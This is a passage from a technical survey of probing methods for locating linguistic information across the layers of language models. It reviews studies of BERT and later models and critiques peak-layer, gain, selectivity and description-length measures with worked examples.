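*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tests the claims about order and location statistically. It puts the eight tasks in pipeline order, from parts of speech to relations, and correlates their positions with the two measures. Pipeline position correlates only weakly with the centre of gravity (r = 0.319, p = 0.44) but strongly with the expected layer (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005).

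The low correlation is weaker evidence against the pipeline than it looks. The task order used for the correlation puts semantic proto-roles and relations last, although Tenney and colleagues had not placed them after coreference. The mixing weights for these two tasks were close to even over layers 0 to 24. Exactly even weights give a centre of gravity of 12 for any task, so the centres for these two fall near the middle of the network and lower the correlation. The result does show that the centre of gravity cannot place tasks with near-even weights.

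The high correlation for the expected layer may instead reflect how widely each task's difference scores are spread over the layers. Niu and colleagues measured how concentrated the scores are by their divergence from a uniform distribution. This divergence correlates with pipeline order almost as strongly as the expected layer does (r = −0.869, p = 0.005), with scores more spread out for later tasks. It also correlates strongly with task difficulty (r = −0.879). The largest difference score falls within the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight.

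Small gains at later layers can raise a task's expected layer even when its largest gain comes early. Suppose that the probe score for task A rises by 0.20 at layer 1 and does not change afterwards. The score for task B also rises by 0.20 at layer 1, and then by 0.01 at each of layers 2 to 24. The expected layer is 1 for task A and 3.19 / 0.43 = 7.4 for task B, although both have their largest gain at layer 1. When every task peaks early, a high expected layer mostly reflects a long tail of small gains, so "later on average" means nearly the same thing as "more spread out".

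The claim about location therefore fails for the semantic tasks. An expected layer of 7.4 does not mean that anything in particular happens around layer 7. Tenney and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that semantic information is spread across the whole network. The claim is weaker but still holds for the syntactic tasks, whose mixing weights did gather in a few layers. Niu and colleagues go further, saying that the last three tasks cannot be localised at all. That seems too strong for coreference, because Tenney and colleagues describe its mixing weights as more concentrated in BERT than in the recurrent model ELMo.

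Niu and colleagues also call it a fallacy to average layer numbers. The numbers give the order of the layers, but the step from layer 2 to layer 3 may not be as large as the step from 22 to 23. Uneven steps can change which task seems to come first. For example, if one task gets half of its gain at layer 1 and half at layer 10, its average is 5.5, so a task that gets all of its gain at layer 5 seems to come earlier. But if most of the network's processing happened between layers 1 and 5, spacing the layers by the amount of processing would put the second task later. The objection doesn't apply when one task has accumulated at least as large a share of its total gain as the other at every layer, because its average is then no higher under any spacing. Researchers can check this by plotting the accumulated shares.

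As an alternative, Niu and colleagues ranked the 24 layers by difference score for each task and compared that ranking with the order of the layers using Kendall's τ. This coefficient is the number of pairs that agree with a predicted order minus the number that contradict it, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. A value of 1 means that the difference scores fall at every step from the first layer to the last, and a task that relies on deep layers should have a low value. The coefficient was 0.659 for parts of speech, 0.493 for dependencies, 0.428 for coreference, 0.413 for constituents and 0.333 for semantic roles.

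On this measure coreference comes slightly before constituents, although the pipeline puts them near opposite ends. Without parts of speech, the other four tasks form six pairs. Three agree with the reported order and three contradict it, which is what a random order would give on average. Across all eight tasks the coefficients do fall along the pipeline (r = −0.793, p = 0.02), largely because parts of speech are at one end and relations, with a coefficient of 0.261, are at the other. Niu and colleagues had to read the ranks from unlabelled bar charts, so small differences between tasks may not mean much. Parts of speech still come early on this measure, but the order of the tasks after them is much less certain.

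### Syntax and semantics in the same layers

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah reached a similar conclusion to Tenney and colleagues in the same year, with a simpler design. For each of ten tasks, they fitted one probe per layer of BERT-base. They described surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Niu and colleagues later used these scores to list each task's *peak layer*, the layer where its probe scored highest.

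| Level | Peak layer of each task |
|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length 3, words present 4 |
| Syntactic | Tree depth 6, top constituents 7, swapped neighbouring words 9 |
| Semantic | Subject number 6, object number 7, tense 9, swapped clauses 9, replaced word 12 |

The surface tasks peak first, but each of the three syntactic tasks peaks at the same layer as at least one semantic task. Kendall's τ between the peak layers and the three levels (surface, syntactic and semantic) is 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the two surface tasks. Niu and colleagues also assigned each task its own layer, choosing the assignment that maximised the product of the accuracies. With this assignment, τ dropped from 0.455 to 0.049 when they left out the surface tasks. The data therefore support a division between surface properties and everything else, but give little support to one between syntax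 and semantics.

How much this counts against the pipeline depends on which tasks are labeled syntactic and which semantic. Niu and colleagues agree with one of their reviewers that tense and grammatical number are arguably syntactic. If the three tasks that test them move to the syntactic group, τ for the eight tasks rises from 0.269 to 0.60 with the same peak layers, and no pair contradicts the predicted order. But only two semantic tasks would remain, too few to establish a pattern either way. The result therefore refutes the original description by its own definitions, but it does not show that syntax and semantics share their layers under every reasonable definition.

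The layer where a probe's accuracy peaks can change with the random seed or the choice of test sentences when other layers score nearly as high. Accuracy on tense, for example, differed by only 0.3 percentage points between layer 6, in the middle of the network, and layer 11, near the top.

Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc to measure this variation. For each layer, a small recurrent network assigns attention weights to the tokens and combines their vectors into one. A second set of attention weights combines the layer vectors, and a classifier predicts the label from the result. The layer weights can differ from sentence to sentence, whereas Tenney and colleagues used one set for each task. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the same ten tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded 30 rounds of training for each seed.

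The outcome resembled their reanalysis, with τ at 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. With 600 records per task, this result depends less on the luck of a single run, but it still covers only the same ten tasks, and researchers dispute how far attention weights reveal what a classifier relies on. Within a task, the layer with the largest weight varied between sentences, with a standard deviation from 0.58 layers for tree depth to 2.36 for tense. For detecting swapped words, that standard deviation was 2.16 with one seed and 0.78 with another. Some of what a single set of probes appears to show about BERT therefore results from the probes' training.

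Token positions were much more stable. For nine of the ten tasks, GridLoc put most of its weight on the same token at nearly every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense, such as the subject noun for subject number and the verb for tense. For the tenth task, tree depth, the probe attended to prepositions at layer 3.19 on average and to nouns at layer 7.33. Niu and colleagues point out that prepositions and nouns are both word classes, which belong to a single level of the pipeline, yet they appear at different depths. This conflicts with a scheme that assigns one band of layers to each linguistic level.

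### The claim in newer models

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) says that work assigning linguistic levels to layers has largely been abandoned because its methods could not disentangle their results, and that few studies went beyond BERT. An attempt to update this work circulated in 2025 as *Echoes of BERT*. It reported that recent models such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 follow BERT's order, from syntax in the early layers to coreference and relations in the late ones. The version published in July 2026, Li and Subramani (2026), *Model Internal Sleuthing*, no longer contains that analysis and focuses on two properties of single words, the lexeme (the dictionary word behind a form, such as "walk" for "walked") and the inflection (such as past tense or plural).

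The final paper covers 25 models, from BERT to language models with 8 billion parameters, and uses both linear and small nonlinear probes. Li and Subramani found that linear probes could recover inflection at almost every depth, with accuracies in English near 0.9 or above, while accuracy for the lexeme usually fell with depth. Neither property needs information from across the sentence the way coreference does, so the results cannot confirm or refute the pipeline order in modern models, though they do show a problem with peak layers.

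Linear probe accuracy for inflection in BERT-base rose from 0.934 at the embeddings to 0.977 halfway up the network, then fell to 0.951 at the top. Li and Subramani also trained the same kind of probe on a control task in which every word form has a random label, and subtracted its accuracy. The difference, called selectivity, rose throughout the network, from 0.348 to 0.609. Accuracy therefore peaks in the middle of the network, while selectivity peaks at the top. Most of the rise in selectivity came from the control task, where accuracy fell from 0.586 to 0.342 as word forms became harder to recognise. Nonlinear probes were on average less selective than linear ones, so giving the probe more capacity did not settle which layer inflection belongs to.

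Summaries by depth remain in use all the same. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, probed three language models for relations between words, such as synonymy and antonymy. They report each relation's peak layer along with a *centre of mass*, which weights every layer number by the probe's accuracy a(l):

centre of mass = Σ l · a(l) / Σ a(l)

They divide the result by the highest layer number to scale it from 0 to 1. The scaled value was near 0.5 for every relation in every model. They conclude that most of the signal is in the middle layers, and cite Tenney and colleagues in support.

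The formula would give about the same answer for almost any curve, because it includes the accuracy that a probe reaches even at its worst layer. A flat curve has a centre of mass of 0.5. In a 32-layer model where accuracy is 0.6 in the lower half and 0.8 in the upper half, the centre of mass is 0.54, but subtracting the lowest accuracy first would move it to 0.76. The peak layers in the study are no more informative about order, since they shifted between models without a consistent pattern and had wide confidence intervals. Diera and Scherp conclude that no single layer holds these relations, and the data support that conclusion better than they support a concentration in the middle layers.

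Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, avoid this problem by weighting each layer by its selectivity above that of the lowest-scoring layer when they compute a property's centre. They probed five encoders and five decoders for 58 properties of words that psychologists have measured, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. Frequency and similar properties of word use tended to have lower centres than experiential and emotional properties. For vectors averaged over many sentences, the order correlated above 0.30 between every pair of models, and sometimes above 0.70 between models of the same architecture. The order of readability is therefore at least partly shared across models rather than peculiar to BERT.

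But that order concerns facts about individual words, and Tikhomirova and Wulff interpret it as a difference in how accessible the properties are to a linear probe. It is not evidence that a network derives emotional tone from frequency. The apparent location of each property also depended on how they extracted the vectors. Words presented alone gave later, sharper peaks, while words in sentences gave flatter curves that stayed at 80 to 90% of their maximum through much of the network. Switching extraction methods changed the profiles about as much as switching models did.

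## Measuring what each layer adds

The layer with the highest probe score may not be the layer that contributed most to it. Suppose a probe's accuracy is 60% at layer 0, 75% at layer 1, 80% at layer 2 and 82% at layer 3. Layer 3 has the highest score, but layer 1 added 15 of the 22 points gained since layer 0 (68%), while layer 2 added 5 and layer 3 added 2. Layer 3 scores highest because the residual stream carries forward most of what the earlier layers made readable.

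The peak layer is the place to read from if one wants a good classifier. Odonnat and colleagues looked for a single place that would suit many tasks. In language models, reading the output of the second normalisation step at 60% of the depth recovered on average 86% of the improvement available from choosing the best layer and component for each task. But to find where a property became readable, one has to compare layers.

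### Five ways to score a layer

Let Acc(l) be the held-out accuracy of a probe on layer l, and let [l; m] be the concatenated vectors of layers l and m.

| Measure | Formula | What the probe on layer l has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Baselined score | Acc(l) − Acc(0) | A probe on the input embedding |
| Conditional score | Acc([l; 0]) − Acc(0) | The same, but with the embedding also available to the probe on layer l |
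| Local gain | Acc(l) − Acc(l−1) | A probe on the previous layer |
| Local conditional gain | Acc([l; l−1]) − Acc(l−1) | The same, but with the previous layer also available to the probe on layer l |

A fifth measure, *emergent information*, turns the local conditional gains into shares of a total. If C(l) is the local conditional gain at layer l, the share of layer l is

E(l) = max(0, C(l)) / Σ max(0, C(k)), summed over k = 1, …, L

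The baselined score subtracts the same number from every layer's accuracy, so it peaks at the same layer as the raw accuracy. It can also miss what a layer adds. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a layer that encodes a word's part of speech only when it is not the usual one for that word. Most words have their usual part of speech, so a probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on the embeddings, and the baselined score would be negative even though the layer holds exactly the information that the embeddings lack.

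Their remedy, *conditional probing*, gives the probe the vectors from both layer 0 and layer l, so that layer l only has to supply what layer 0 lacks. This changed the trends for parts of speech. In the recurrent model ELMo, the baselined score fell from 0.20 bits at the first contextual layer to 0.16 at the second, while the conditional score fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer encoder similar to BERT, the baselined score declined in the later layers, but the information that layer 0 could not supply lasted much deeper into the network. The decline therefore came mostly from the layers gradually losing what the word itself reveals. Conditioning on layer 0 did not change the trends for named entities and sentiment.

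For a non-local quantity, layer 0 is a weak baseline because the starting vector at one position contains almost no information about the other positions. Garg instead uses a simple description of the whole input as the baseline. One test used Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. The baseline recorded which player had placed each disc and ignored all flips. Linear probes predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with 0.768 accuracy from the baseline alone and 0.767 with the network's hidden state added, so the hidden state contributed nothing that a linear probe could use. But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", adding the hidden state raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989. The network had made the effect of the flips linearly readable, though only in this relative form.

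*Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2022) introduced the two local measures by moving the baseline from layer 0 to the previous layer. The local gain is the gain defined earlier. If a layer makes some examples readable and an equal number unreadable, its local gain is zero, but its local conditional gain can still be positive because the probe keeps access to the previous layer.

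In the residual stream, the state after layer l is the previous state plus the layer's update, so a linear probe given both states can do exactly what it could do given the previous state and the update separately. The local conditional gain therefore measures how much the update helps a linear probe that already has the previous state. This equivalence is exact only if no normalisation follows the addition, so it is approximate for BERT, which normalises after adding.

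### Gains in seven BERT models

Kunz and Kuhlmann applied these measures to seven 12-layer BERT models, one each for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. They drew the probes' training data from 1,000 sentences per language and averaged the accuracies over ten random seeds. Their probe was a small nonlinear network with 64 hidden units.

Kunz and Kuhlmann chose two pairs of tasks in which one task should need deeper processing than the other. For the first pair, the probe predicted parts of speech, and they scored it separately on words with the most frequent tag for their form and on words with any other tag. If "walk" is usually a verb, you can only tell from context that it is a noun in "a long walk", so they expected infrequent tags to emerge in deeper layers. For the second pair, the probe predicted the distance from a word to its head (its syntactic *parent*)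 or to its head's head (its *grandparent*). They expected grandparents to emerge later, as Blevins and colleagues had found in recurrent networks.

The table gives averages over the seven models. The first four rows show the layer at which each measure is highest.

| | Frequent tags | Infrequent tags | Parents | Grandparents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy or baselined score | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
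| Conditional score | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Local gain | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Local conditional gain | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Emergent information from layer 1 | 24% | 35% | 20% | 16% |
| Emergent information from layers 1 to 3 | 76% | 77% | 67% | 61% |

Raw accuracy gave the expected order for the tags, peaking later for infrequent tags than for frequent ones in all seven models. The local conditional gain did not support that order in any model. It peaked earlier for infrequent tags in four models and at the same layer in the other three. It peaked later for grandparents than for parents in two models, earlier in two and at the same layer in three.

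Most of the gains came from the first three of the 12 layers. They supplied about 76% of the total gain for tagging and over 60% for parents and grandparents, compared with the 25% they would supply if every layer contributed equally. The raw scores therefore peaked in middle layers that were adding little.

Only the shares of emergent information give the expected order some support, and only for the second pair. In five of the seven models, the first three layers supplied a larger share for parents than for grandparents. This is weak evidence, because seven coin tosses give at least five heads 23% of the time.

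The models also differed widely. For frequent tags, the share of the first three layers ranged from 47% in the German model to 97% in the Hebrew one. For infrequent tags, layer 1 alone supplied 55% in the Finnish model and 3% in the Turkish one. Kunz and Kuhlmann do not attribute these differences to the languages, because the models also had different training data and training details. A result from a single model, such as English BERT, is therefore a poor guide to where a property generally emerges.

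Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the features that help their probes most are "surprisingly shallow". Their results show that context helps most as soon as any of it is available, but not that layer 1 does most of the computation needed to find a grandparent. As Tenney and colleagues suggested for their own early gains, shallow cues may be enough for many examples, while the harder ones take several more layers and add only a few points. A layer's share of the gain reflects how many more examples the probe gets right, which may have little to do with how much of the computation happens in that layer.

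### Accuracy points and bits

Comparing gains assumes that a point of accuracy is worth the same everywhere on the curve, which is not true of information. Consider a yes-or-no property whose two answers are equally common, and a probe whose stated confidence always equals its accuracy p. The usable information is then

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Raising probe accuracy from 50% to 55% adds 0.007 bits of usable information, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.183 bits, about 25 times as much. In the example with accuracies of 60, 75, 80 and 82%, the usable information would be 0.029, 0.189, 0.278 and 0.320 bits. Layer 1 would account for 55% of the increase in bits, compared with 68% of the increase in accuracy, and layer 3 would account for 14% instead of 9%.

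Which layer adds the most can also depend on the unit of measurement. In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, to continue number sequences that had random digits mixed in. At each layer they estimated the mutual information between the last token's state and the correct answer, and measured accuracy when the model produced its answer directly from that layer. The information estimate rose most at layer 8, from 0.155 to 0.259, while accuracy rose most at layer 10, from 20.6% to 64.3%.

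Their estimate compares the pattern of similarities among the hidden states with the pattern among the answers' embeddings. It therefore depends on the geometry of the states as well as their content, which can bias a comparison between the two layers. At layer 12, the estimate fell from 0.330 to 0.150, while accuracy fell only from 71.7% to 70.5%. So the estimate can fall sharply while the model remains almost as able to answer as before.

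Researchers can avoid the problem with accuracy by scoring probes in bits of usable information. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) plots how this measure changes from layer to layer. It uses the *logit lens* in place of a trained probe, applying the model's own output layer to each intermediate state. This avoids probe overfitting, but if an early layer stores a property in a format the output layer doesn't read, the property will seem absent.

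A gain, like a raw score, should be compared with the largest value it could have reached. On the changed test data where Garg's probe score and its upper limit fell together, the conditional score also roughly halved, but it stayed at about 95% of the largest gain that linear probes could get from the full input. Emergent information is instead a share of the gain that the layers achieved. The shares can therefore be identical for a task on which the network gains 2 points in total and one on which it gains 40, so readers also need the total.

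### Larger inputs and noisy differences

Joining two layers doubles the probe's input, from 768 numbers to 1,536 in a base-size model. With unlimited data the extra numbers would do no harm, because the probe could ignore them. Hewitt and colleagues prove that conditional usable information is never negative. With a finite training set, extra inputs give the probe more chance patterns to fit. In Garg's experiment, a probe scored 0.60 on the hidden state alone and 0.59 on the hidden state joined to the baseline, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Kunz and Kuhlmann's plots for Czech and Turkish show local conditional gains of around −0.5 points at some layers. A nonlinear probe can also overstate the gain by combining features from two layers in a way that the network never does.

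Hewitt and colleagues give both probes the same number of inputs by filling the empty half of the baseline probe's input with zeros. The risk of overfitting still differs, because a weight attached to a zero has no effect. A stricter control would fill that half with layer-l vectors from other examples chosen at random, which vary as much as the real ones but carry no information about the label.

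For Kunz and Kuhlmann's models, conditioning on the previous layer made little difference. It changed the shares of emergent information by an average of 5.6 percentage points for tagging and 3.9 for parents and grandparents, which is smaller than the average differences between the paired tasks (16.9 and 11.1 points). They conclude that the simpler local gain is defensible, although they prefer the conditional form for theoretical reasons.

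Both local measures are differences between two noisy scores. If each accuracy has an independent standard error of 1 point, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 points. A gain of 2 points could then easily be due to chance, even though an accuracy of 82% is quite precise. Some of the error cancels, because probes on neighbouring layers fail on many of the same test examples. Averaging over ten seeds also helps, but it doesn't remove the variation from the choice of 1,000 training sentences.

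Emergent information replaces negative gains with zero and keeps positive ones, so some of this noise is counted as gain. With a standard error of 1.4 points, a layer that adds nothing appears to contribute 0.56 points on average. If nine such layers followed the three in the opening example, they would add about 5 points to the total of 22, and layer 1's share would fall from 68% to about 55%. This bias spreads the measured gain over the whole network, so it cannot explain why Kunz and Kuhlmann found the gain concentrated in the first few layers, and the true concentration is, if anything, greater.

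### Gains that repeat or come from elsewhere

Local gains add up to the total rise in accuracy only if the losses are included. When a property becomes harder to read and then easier again, adding up only the gains counts the same information twice. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that such swings would make all their local measures less meaningful. One possible case is the masked-word model of Voita and colleagues, in which estimated information about a token's identity fell and then recovered near the top.

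*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* contains a clearer example. The study hid one of eight numbers in a text of about 16,000 tokens and trained a probe to identify it from the final token's state. One model alternated layers of ordinary attention with layers of windowed attention, which reads only a window of 128 tokens. Its accuracy peaked at 85.0% at layer 13 (of 18, numbered from 0), but the largest gain, 43.5 points, came at layer 9. From layer 9 to layer 13, accuracy went from 76.6% to 61.5%, 75.8%, 69.1% and 85.0%, rising at each layer with ordinary attention and falling at each layer with windowed attention. With 2,000 test examples, these swings are far too large to be chance.

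All the positive gains in that model add up to 103.6 points, although only 87.5 points separate guessing from a perfect score. Conditioning on the previous layer would not solve this, because layer 10 had made the number harder to read and layer 11 would get credit for restoring it. Conditioning on every earlier layer would. For a suitable family of probes, the usable information then adds up exactly:

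Σ I_V(h(l) → Y | h(0), …, h(l−1)) = H_V(Y | h(0)) − H_V(Y | h(0), …, h(L))

where the sum runs over l = 1, …, L and no term is negative. The drawback is the size of the input, which reaches 9,984 numbers at the top of a 12-layer model with 768 numbers per layer. Tenney and colleagues' cumulative probes kept the input small by reading a weighted sum of the layers instead.

The 43.5-point gain at layer 9 also came from information at another position, since the hidden number was in the text from the start. When the study limited ordinary attention to about 2,000 tokens, all its mixed-attention models became much worse at predicting words that depend on distant text, but the same limit on the more efficient attention had little effect. These results support this account, and here the gains correctly identified the kind of layer that retrieves distant information. For a sum or a parse, a researcher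 would need to probe the other positions at earlier layers to rule out a copied result before concluding that the layer did the calculation.

### Probing the update

Another alternative to subtracting probe scores is to subtract the states and probe the difference. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a linear classifier to identify the abstract rule behind an example from each layer's update, which is the state after the layer minus the state before it. It trains the classifier on examples written in one vocabulary and tests it on examples in another, then swaps the two and averages the accuracies. A probe that had only learned which words go with which rule would fail this test. Chang and colleagues also analysed updates and found that those of the middle layers shared the most information with the answer.

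However, a probe can read a feature from a layer's update even when the layer doesn't contribute to that feature. If a layer halves the strength of a feature, for example, its update is minus half of that feature, which a probe can still read. Probing the update alone can also understate its usefulness. In the earlier example with two bits, the feed-forward sub-layer writes only their product. A linear probe on the product alone predicts whether the bits differ with 75% accuracy, but adding the product to the two bits raises a linear probe's accuracy from 50% to 100%. The local conditional gain handles both cases correctly because its probe also has the previous state. The gain is zero for the layer that halves the feature and 50 points for the sub-layer that writes the product.

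## Rising curves caused by the probe and the way it is scored

Even a correctly calculated gain can come from the measurement rather than the network. A probe curve can rise even when every layer encodes the property equally well, because the property is easier for the probe to extract from later layers.

### The size of the states

Suppose the state after a layer is a single number h = s·y. Here y is the target, with mean 0 and variance 1, and s is a scale that differs between layers. There is no noise, so dividing by s recovers y exactly at every layer. A ridge probe ŷ = w·h with a penalty of 1 minimises

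(1 − ws)² + w²

because the average of (y − wsy)² is (1 − ws)² when y has variance 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = s/(s² + 1). The prediction is then ŷ = k·y, with

k = s²/(s² + 1)

The penalty shrinks every prediction from y to ky. This leaves an error of (1 − k)y, so R² = 1 − (1 − k)².

| Scale s | Shrinkage k | R² with the penalty fixed at 1 | R² after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
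| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.997 | 0.75 |

If s doubled from one layer to the next across four layers, the curve would rise from 0.36 to 0.997 without any change in what the layers encode.

The size of the effect depends on how large the penalty is relative to the amount of data. The example weighs the penalty against the average squared error. When a program sums the errors instead, the same penalty corresponds to λ = n for n training examples. With summed errors, λ = 1 and 1,000 examples, R² would exceed 0.9999 at every scale in the table. A researcher who confuses the two conventions can therefore apply a far stronger penalty than intended. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that weighing the penalty against the average error cut the accuracy of a probe classifier trained on 64,000 examples from 0.978 to 0.418 at one layer.

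In many transformers the states do grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a reason. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add on average, so the sum has length about √L after L layers. A later layer must then add a longer vector to have the same influence, which makes the stream grow even faster. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, also report that residual stream vectors get longer with depth. In the example, fourfold growth from s = 0.5 would raise R² from 0.36 to 0.96.

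However, this growth is in the length of the whole vector, and the part that encodes a given property may grow more slowly or not at all. Growth also varies between models. Those that normalise after each addition, such as BERT, keep the length roughly constant. *Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026) reports that the length grew linearly with depth in one encoder but was already between 200 and 300 at the first block of a similar one.

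*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports an example of this confound. It measured how much random noise added to the states a probe could tolerate, and found that tolerance varied with depth. Most of that variation disappeared when every layer was scaled to the same root-mean-square size and the probes were retrained.

Standardising each number in the state, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation in the training data, removes the rise in the example. Every layer then has s = 1, and the curve is flat at 0.75, which is still too low. Choosing the penalty separately for each layer on validation data removes the rise and corrects the level. Multiplying the states by s has the same effect on the predictions as dividing the penalty by s², so a wide enough range of penalties brings every layer close to 1. The range can easily be too narrow. In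 *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of brain recordings, 45 of 120 selected penalties were at one end of the range.

As a side effect, standardising high-dimensional vectors makes dimensions that barely vary count as much as the rest, even if they contain mostly noise. Without standardising, a uniform penalty favours the dimensions that vary most, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) explains. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that standardising cannot change whether a linear probe is able to separate the classes, but it can change which solution a penalised probe finds. Dividing each layer by a single number is a gentler alternative that puts the layers on the same scale while keeping the differences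 within them.

Refitting the whole curve at several penalties shows whether its shape depends on the penalty. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) did this for TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, varying the penalty by a factor of 10,000 over 45 datasets. Accuracy jumped by 0.291 to 0.321 between layers 8 and 9 at every penalty, so the penalty did not cause the jump.

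### Training time and training data

A probe that stops training early can produce the same rise with no penalty at all. In the example, suppose the probe starts at w = 0 and takes t steps of gradient descent on half the average squared error, with step size η. Each step multiplies the remaining error, 1 − ws, by 1 − ηs². After t steps,

R² = 1 − (1 − ηs²)^(2t)

With η = 0.01 and 100 steps, R² is 0.39 at s = 0.5, 0.87 at s = 1 and above 0.999 at s = 2. Many studies train probes with Adam, which weakens this effect by adapting the step size to each weight. But a state half as large still needs a weight twice as large, and the larger weight takes more steps to reach. Training every probe until its loss stops falling exposes the problem. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* refitted some of its probes this way, and the findings it rechecked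 held.

A small training set can also make a curve rise. Suppose the best linear probe would explain 80% of the target's variance at each of two layers, but the states vary along 700 directions at the first layer and only 100 at the second. For normally distributed states, ordinary least squares fitted to n examples in d directions has an expected test error of

σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1))

where σ² is the unexplained variance, here 0.2. With 1,000 examples, R² is about 0.33 at the first layer and 0.78 at the second. With 100,000 examples it is 0.80 at both. Researchers can detect this by fitting the probes on growing amounts of data. If the gap between two layers keeps shrinking, at least part of it reflects a shortage of examples.

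The split between training and test data can also make the curve rise, especially for non-local quantities. Suppose all the words of a sentence share a label, such as the depth of its parse tree, and some of those words are in the training set while others are in the test set. A word's vector contains little information about which sentence it came from at layer 0, but may contain a lot after several attention sub-layers. A probe can then identify the sentence and output the label it learned for it, so the curve would rise even if each sentence's label were random. Keeping all the words of a sentence, or all the patches of an image, on the same side of the split prevents this. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* took the same precaution with pairs of answers to one question.

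### Control tasks

A powerful probe may learn the labels itself instead of reading what the network computed. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the *control task* and the selectivity score that Li and Subramani later used. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

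On the first contextual layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random tags, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs or units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

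A rise in selectivity can also be misleading. Between ELMo's first and second contextual layers, the linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy fell by 0.6 points, but its selectivity rose by 5.4 because accuracy on the control task fell by 6.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to read near the input. This is a good reason to doubt that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but it does not show that the second layer does, since selectivity rises whenever words become harder to recognise. When a bilinear probe (one that scores pairs of words) predicted each word's head, selectivity instead fell from 6.7 at the first layer to 6.2 at the second.

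*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the related objection that control accuracy may not depend only on the probe. Its probe, which prompts the language model itself, scored 74.48% on the control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. The falling control accuracy in ELMo supports the objection, because the probe stayed the same across layers. Plotting real and control accuracy separately, as well as their difference, shows which of them changed.

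Assigning random labels to words is also the wrong control when a probe could exploit something other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching a state from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave each position a fixed random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, so their scores depended on more than position. Patches near the top of a photograph often show distant things, so a similar control for scene depth would give each patch location a fixed random distance.

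### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed counting the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Imagine that a sender knows the states and their labels, and a receiver knows only the states. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes out without a model, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this until the receiver has every label. If block i ends at example tᵢ and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, the total length is

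t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their states)

This *online code* is short when a probe predicts well after seeing few examples. Voita and Titov also tested a *variational code*, which adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed to encode the labels. The two codes gave similar results.

The table shows their results for parts of speech in ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers.

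| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Online code for the real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | −2.6 | 173 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 5.6 | 96 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 7.9 | 115 kilobits |

Description length distinguished real labels from random ones more reliably than accuracy did. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of ten probe settings, but description length was always shorter for the real labels. Description length also distinguished layer 1 from layer 2, although their accuracies were almost the same.

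But description length and selectivity rank these two layers in opposite order. Description length improves with anything that makes the labels easier to learn, including word identity, while selectivity subtracts the benefit of word identity. The layer at which "part of speech" peaks therefore depends on whether recognising the word should count towards the score. Scale can also affect description length, since a probe with fixed training settings can learn faster when the states have larger values.

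### Simple probes or the strongest probe

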